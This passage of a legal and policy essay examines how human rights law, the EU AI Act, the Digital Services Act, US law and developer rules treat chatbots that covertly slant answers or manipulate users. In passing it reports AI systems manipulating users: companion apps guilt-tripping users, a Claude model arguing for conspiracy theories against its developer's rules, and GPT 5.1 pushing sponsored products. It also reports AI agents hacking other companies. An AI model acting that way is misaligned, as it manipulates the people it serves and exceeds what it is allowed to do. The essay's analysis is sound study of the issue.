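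Much depends on what the company knows. Criminal law recognises states of mind between purpose and accident, such as recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A company that looked for the bias and tried to remove it would not be manipulating anyone on most accounts. If it found the bias and kept it because users accepted slanted suggestions more often, that might count as manipulation even on an account that requires intent. A company that never looked for the bias is the hardest case. It would probably be careless in Klenk's sense, but it would be hard to show that it covertly targeted its users.

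**Undisclosed paid steering.** All four accounts can treat undisclosed paid steering as manipulation, so whether it violates the right depends on how serious it is. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid its persuasion had a large effect, but on a trivial choice. The case for a violation would be much stronger if a political party secretly paid an apparently neutral chatbot to recommend it to undecided voters. It would be stronger still if a religious group paid for recommendations to people who had just told the chatbot about a death in the family, because the stakes would be high and the users vulnerable.

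**Omissions ordered by a state.** A government requires chatbots to leave out events that embarrass it, as China's rules very probably led DeepSeek to do. The source and the intention are clear, but how well the means are hidden varies, since a refusal is much easier to notice than an answer with little detail. How serious the omission is depends heavily on what else people can read. A user in a country with a free press can look up the event in seconds, but if the state also censors newspapers and search engines, the chatbot is part of a system that leaves people little control over what they believe.

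Such omissions may violate freedom of thought, but they more obviously violate the right to receive information under Article 19 of the Covenant. A court could find a violation of Article 19 without deciding what anyone thought, so it would have little reason to rule on freedom of thought as well. China has not ratified the Covenant, so no body could hold it to either right under treaty law.

### Whether an absolute right can cover ordinary influence

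The legal scholar Malcolm Evans warned in 1997 that a broad reading of the right might prohibit all advertising. Ligthart notes that an unrestricted right would also cast doubt on compulsory schooling and on witnesses' duty to say what they remember. The test addresses this concern by excluding open persuasion at the second step and minor interferences at the third. Shaheed reports a similar view among the people consulted, one of whom said that the right does not "shield the individual from the thoughts of others".

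*Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) instead proposes allowing a limited number of exceptions to some parts of the right, as long as they do not impair its essence. Suppose a government secretly instructs chatbots to talk users out of extremist views. Under a threshold, the practice is either serious enough to be forbidden or too minor to be covered, whereas exceptions would let the government argue that it was preventing violence. Exceptions would allow the right to cover more cases, but they would give governments an excuse in the cases where people most need an absolute right. A threshold seems safer, particularly because privacy and consumer law can protect people against minor interferences.

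### Vagueness

Shiner and O'Callaghan, who edited the Cambridge handbook on the right to freedom of thought, write that there is no authority on precisely what the right means. Manipulation is no better defined. A company can hardly comply with a rule if it cannot tell what the rule forbids, and a government could use a vague rule against its critics.

Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues reply that the law often gives difficult terms its own meaning, as it has done with "fair trial" and "torture", and can define thought before scientists agree on what it is. This is only a partial answer, because judges gave those terms their meaning over many cases but have mostly avoided freedom of thought. Yildirim-Vranckaert argues that the right already covers manipulation in principle but has been ineffective in practice because it is so abstract.

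Ordinary laws can be more precise. When France legislated against abusive sects in 2001, parliament dropped a proposed offence of "mental manipulation", which critics considered a threat to religious freedom, and instead extended an existing offence of abusing someone's weakness. Prosecutors must show that the victim was vulnerable or in a state of psychological subjection, and that the abuse led them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. These conditions are still open to interpretation, but a court can hear evidence on each. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues similarly suggest drawing the line between permissible and undue influence in rules for particular contexts rather than in human rights law.

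### Companies and treaties

Human rights treaties do not bind companies, so much depends on the state's duty to protect people from companies. Bielefeldt, who preceded Shaheed as special rapporteur, wrote that governments must take effective measures to prevent violations of freedom of religion or belief, including abuses by non-state actors. This duty requires reasonable effort, so a state that enforces sensible rules would not breach the Covenant just because one operator evaded them. It might breach the Covenant if it knew that parties were buying secret recommendations and did nothing.

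Companies also have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not a treaty, and a user cannot sue a company for breaching them. Amnesty International explains that, under the principles, companies should respect human rights even where national law does not require it. Companies should also carry out due diligence, which means looking for the harm they might do, preventing or reducing it, and reporting on how they deal with it.

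What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A business that writes a hidden instruction to steer voters causes the harm and should stop. The developer that supplied the underlying model may only be linked to the harm. In that case, the developer should press the business to stop, for instance by threatening to withdraw access, and end the relationship if the business continues.

The principles also cover harms that fall below the threshold of seriousness. A court asks how badly an interference affected the person who complains. Under the principles, companies judge severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. A writing assistant that slightly shifts the political views of 100 million people may not violate any one user's freedom of thought, but it clearly calls for due diligence.

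Amnesty finds that generative AI companies have generally fallen short of these standards, and objects that their usage policies shift responsibility onto users. However, Microsoft told Amnesty that an independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI products between September 2024 and April 2025. The value of such an assessment depends on what the firm examined and what the company changed afterwards.

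### Free expression and the right to receive information

Rules against manipulative answers could restrict what chatbots' operators may express and what users may read. An earlier United Nations report by Shaheed describes freedom of belief and freedom of expression as mutually reinforcing, not competing. That is often true, since people need other people's ideas to think. But as Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues point out, one person's expression can interfere with another's thought, for example through advertising tailored to an individual's weaknesses.

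The greater danger is that a government might call any chatbot that criticises it manipulative and order the criticism removed in the name of freedom of thought. The government would then be imposing the same kind of omissions as in the fourth case.

Rules can reduce this danger by regulating how operators influence people rather than which opinions their chatbots express. A duty to disclose payments and political instructions would leave every argument available. It would also respect users who want a one-sided source, such as a believer who chooses a chatbot that answers only from scripture. By Shaheed's criteria, these users' informed consent would count strongly against classifying the influence as manipulation.

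But disclosure has limits. In the book experiment, labels and a warning made no significant difference to what people chose. If manipulation must be hidden, a labelled chatbot does not manipulate anyone, even if it is very effective at selling, though it still might on an account based on carelessness or vulnerability. To go beyond disclosure, a state would have to meet the usual conditions for restricting expression under Article 19, including showing that the restriction was necessary.

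### Proof in a single mind

Individual users can almost never prove that a slanted assistant changed their minds. Courts could instead look at what the operator did and whether it was likely to seriously influence people. The main evidence would be the operator's instructions, contracts and internal tests.

Experiments could then establish the effect on users as a group. Suppose a regulator suspects that an assistant raises the share of people with a certain opinion from 35 to 45 per cent, as happened in the social media experiment. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need about this many people in each of two groups:

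n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.10² ≈ 370

A trial with about 740 people could probably show an effect that none of the assistant's users could prove individually. That would be enough to justify an order to stop, but not to decide which users deserve compensation. The severity would also remain uncertain, because a ten-point rise does not show how much the assistant influenced each person.

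In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the Strasbourg court allowed five Germans to challenge a law on secret surveillance without showing that anyone had spied on them, because the secrecy of the surveillance would otherwise have protected it from challenge. The court upheld the law, and the case concerned privacy. Applying this precedent to a chatbot's hidden instructions would require judges to rule on freedom of thought, which they have so far preferred to avoid.

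## Laws and company rules against manipulative AI

If an ordinary law forbids what a manipulative chatbot does, a regulator can stop it without showing that it violated anyone's freedom of thought. The European Union has such a law, but it covers only manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The United States has no general equivalent and relies mainly on rules against deceiving consumers. Some of the largest AI developers promise more than either legal system requires, but users have few ways to enforce these promises.

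### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, and its ban on manipulative AI took effect on 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to.
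3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies both to the company that supplies a system and to a business that uses it. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, set out how the Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines do not bind courts. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

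Subliminal techniques are of little use in chatbots. Purposefully manipulative techniques are aimed at influencing people in ways that undermine their autonomy, often by exploiting cognitive biases. The Commission says a technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation, since a model can learn it in training. The maker of a companion app therefore could not defend messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye just by showing that nobody had written them into the app's instructions. It would have to show that the behaviour was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions.

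Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. An invented refund rule would normally fall outside the ban, because the Commission is lenient about accidental errors if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards. It is less lenient about systems intended for or used in sensitive areas such as health or elections. The ban also covers some influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it is broader in this respect than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

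On the second condition, the Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it. Accurate information can still mislead if the way it is presented distorts people's decisions, as the EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer law. The selective list of a council candidate's votes could therefore count as misleading even if every item on it is true.

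Authorities only have to prove that a technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. They normally consider its effect on an average member of the group, which avoids much of the difficulty of proving what happened in one person's mind. A trial like the one with 740 people described earlier could be strong evidence, but it would not decide a case by itself, because the "average consumer" in EU law is a legal standard rather than a statistical one.

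Harm is the most restrictive condition. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and judges its significance by factors such as severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and whether the damage can be undone. Even when many people are affected, the effect on each individual must be material. Suppose a chatbot secretly steers a million customers to a product that costs €20 more than an equally good one. Together they lose €20 million, but probably none of them has suffered significant harm.

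### Secret payments for advice

The table applies the conditions to three cases in which a chatbot poses as neutral while someone secretly pays for its recommendation.

| Condition | A €10 novel | A risky fund for a retired person's savings | A parliamentary candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Probably, as it hides the payment | Probably | Probably |
| Impaired ability to decide | Arguable if the description is accurate | Yes, if it plays down the risk | Yes, if it leaves out important facts |
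| Different decision | Likely for some customers | Needs evidence | Needs evidence |
| Significant harm | No | Yes, if a large loss is likely | Doubtful |

Secret payment is misleading because users cannot allow for a conflict of interest they do not know about. But the operator could reply that an accurate description gave users everything they needed to choose a novel. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues illustrates the kind of evidence that might bear on the third condition, since hidden persuasion seems to have changed the choice of at least 18 people in 100.

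Those 18 people would have no case under Article 5, but the European Commission notes that EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead consumers in ways likely to change what they buy, and it forbids undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. When someone is selling something, consumer law is therefore likely to be more useful than the AI Act against most paid steering.

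### Changed opinions without significant harm

A voter whom a chatbot has secretly steered towards a candidate loses no money and suffers no injury. A regulator could argue that swinging an election seriously harms a whole population, since Article 5 does not limit the kinds of harm that count. But this argument is uncertain, because the Commission mostly discusses broader social harm as an addition to individual harm and prefers a narrow reading.

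The ban is even less likely to apply if people change an opinion and do nothing about it. Article 5 requires a decision and significant harm, although the Commission mentions the formation of opinions and beliefs when it explains impaired decision-making. Suppose a government ministry secretly instructs a popular chatbot to weaken its users' religious faith. Thousands of users gradually stop believing, but they keep their jobs, savings and health. This would be among the clearest violations of freedom of thought involving a chatbot, yet Article 5 might not cover it. The ministry might also try to invoke the Act's exemption for national security.

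The Act and the right to freedom of thought also treat good intentions differently. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It places the chatbot outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Freedom of thought does not allow this kind of balancing, although users who had agreed to the treatment would have little reason to complain.

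Other EU rules fill part of the gap. A regulation on political advertising requires disclosure of sponsors and allows targeted online political advertisements only with the explicit consent of the people whose data they use. A party that secretly bought recommendations could breach those rules even if it harmed no voter. The AI Act's transparency rules, in force since August 2026, help less because they require chatbots to make clear that they are AI systems, but not to reveal who paid for an answer or what their system prompt contains.

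### Exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require the system to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, because the people it protects may already find this harder. The Commission's examples include a system that targets older people with deceptive offers and a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent to push them towards violent extremism.

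The list of vulnerabilities is closed. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, and bereavement would probably be excluded for the same reason. The ban would therefore apply to a religious group that paid for a chatbot to recruit mourners only if all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a) were met. Accidental bias against poor people is not automatically exploitation, but it can become so if a company knows that its system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and does not correct it.

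### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and two of its provisions come closer to protecting thought itself. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach does not require significant harm. But the article excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and applies only to platforms that spread their users' content to the public, which does not describe a private chatbot conversation well.

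Article 34 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as "very large". They must assess every year how their services could affect fundamental rights, public debate and elections, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Like the UN Guiding Principles, these duties can cover influence that reaches millions of people but is too slight to seriously harm any one of them.

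These duties already apply to chatbots inside designated services, such as Grok on X or the AI answers in Google Search. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings over Grok's use on X, though these concerned sexualised images rather than slanted answers. A standalone chatbot has the same duties only if it qualifies as a platform or search engine and the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. A chatbot resembles a search engine much more when it searches the web than when it answers from its model alone, so a designation might not cover every conversation.

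### Who enforces the EU rules

The ban on manipulation existed for 18 months before its enforcement rules applied on 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission report. EU governments had until August 2025 to name the responsible authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

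The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, then moved much of the work to the Commission's AI Office. The Office alone now supervises most chatbots that run on their own developer's model, such as ChatGPT, and AI systems inside very large platforms or search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most others, including an airline's chatbot built on another company's model. The amendment also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, from 2 December 2026. It did not change the wording of the two bans on manipulation and exploitation.

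The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and demand access to its AI systems. It could use these powers to uncover the instructions, contracts and internal tests that users never see. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller businesses face the lower of the two. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that national authorities can also have a system corrected, withdrawn or recalled, generally within 15 working days.

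Early enforcement has focused on problems other than manipulation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). There appears to be no published decision yet on manipulation under Article 5, so it is unclear how much harm a court would require.

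### Council of Europe instruments

In a declaration of February 2019, well before ChatGPT, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that finely targeted, subconscious persuasion by algorithms could affect people's cognitive autonomy and their right to form opinions. It encouraged governments to hold public debates on where to draw the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation, and to consider protection beyond existing privacy law. The declaration addresses influence on thought more directly than the AI Act does, but it is not binding and gives users no right to complain.

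The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, to enter into force. Parties must take measures to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, as part of protecting democratic processes. They must apply the treaty to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but can choose other suitable measures for the rest of the private sector. A state could therefore meet its obligations without banning companies from slanting their chatbots' answers.

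The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most specific of the three documents. It treats the problem as a matter of freedom of expression, which in the European Convention includes the freedom to hold opinions. The committee that adopted it warns that training a model to please its users can reinforce their beliefs and prejudices, and that badly designed safety filters can become a form of manipulation or censorship. It also warns that a chatbot's memory of past conversations could help it predict and influence what a user does next.

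The warning about flattery has better experimental support than the one about memory. Treating the issue as a matter of freedom of expression has a practical advantage because judges have decided far more cases on that right than on freedom of thought.

### The United States

American consumer law offers fairly strong protection against companies that secretly take money to have their chatbots recommend a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Hiding such a payment fits that description well, even if each customer loses only a few dollars. But the rule covers commerce, so it seldom applies to a chatbot that slants its answers for political reasons.

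States have added laws on chatbots, most of them narrow. Since 2019 California has banned using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while deceiving people about its artificial identity. An operator can comply by disclosing that it is a bot, even if its advice is slanted. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against encouraging suicide, and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000. Utah requires mental health chatbots to label advertisements and name the sponsor. Texas has a provision headed "Manipulation of human behavior", but it covers only AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

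The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how much further such laws can go, because it protects speech only against the government. A company that secretly adjusts its chatbot to favour a candidate does not violate users' constitutional rights, but a law ordering it to stop might violate the company's. Political speech has the strongest protection, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content on free speech grounds. Misleading advertising is not protected, so rules on paid product recommendations are much safer in court.

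Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the companion app Character.AI was protected speech. If other courts agree, legislators will have more freedom to regulate chatbots, including by suppressing answers they dislike. Either way, Article 18 of the International Covenant would offer users little help, because the United States ratified the Covenant but declared that its main provisions cannot be enforced directly in American courts.

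### What developers promise

Some developers' rules against manipulation apply even without a sale or significant harm. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models, Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Anthropic treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but may not turn it against users' basic interests, for instance through false urgency or threats. As written, this would cover the ministry that secretly undermined its users' faith.

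OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Since a revision in October 2026, its five central values have included human agency, as well as honesty and transparency. Versions from 2025 described steering more concretely and listed selective emphasis and omitting relevant viewpoints as ways a model might push an agenda. That description would fit the slanted account of the council candidate better than most legal definitions.

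In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities rather than rules for each conversation. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The manipulation threshold is reached if people could misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company later reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The framework addresses mass manipulation more than everyday manipulation, because a model below the threshold can still mislead individual users.

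These documents set out how companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always comply. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy theory experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly followed instructions to argue for the theories, which appears to conflict with Anthropic's rule. In Wu and colleagues' tests of sponsored recommendations, GPT 5.1 often interrupted a purchase with a sponsored alternative. Companies can also change their rules at will. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework for dangerous capabilities and said it would address persuasion through its other policies.

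Developers mostly check their own compliance, with some outside testing. The AI Office can check part of it because, since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed an EU code of practice that requires developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, but focuses on large populations and important decision-makers. In the United States, the FTC could treat a company's broken public promise as deception if the promise misled consumers about the product.

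### What a user can do after a breach

Anyone in the EU who has grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the responsible authority, even if the chatbot did not harm them personally. A successful complaint may lead to a fine or an order to change the system, but the user receives no compensation. A customer who bought something because of hidden advertising can use consumer law to seek damages, a lower price or an end to the contract.

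New EU product liability rules, which will apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, so a person might have a claim if a chatbot caused them serious depression, but not if it only changed their religion or their vote. An American user can report a company to the FTC or a state attorney general. They can often also sue under state consumer law, but usually need to show a financial loss to do so.

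All of these remedies depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. Someone who suspects a slanted answer can save the conversation, ask the question again and compare the replies, but detecting a slight slant would take hundreds of answers. Employees who wrote a hidden instruction or handled the contract for a hidden payment are the most likely to know about it. EU law protects employees from retaliation when they report breaches of the AI Act.
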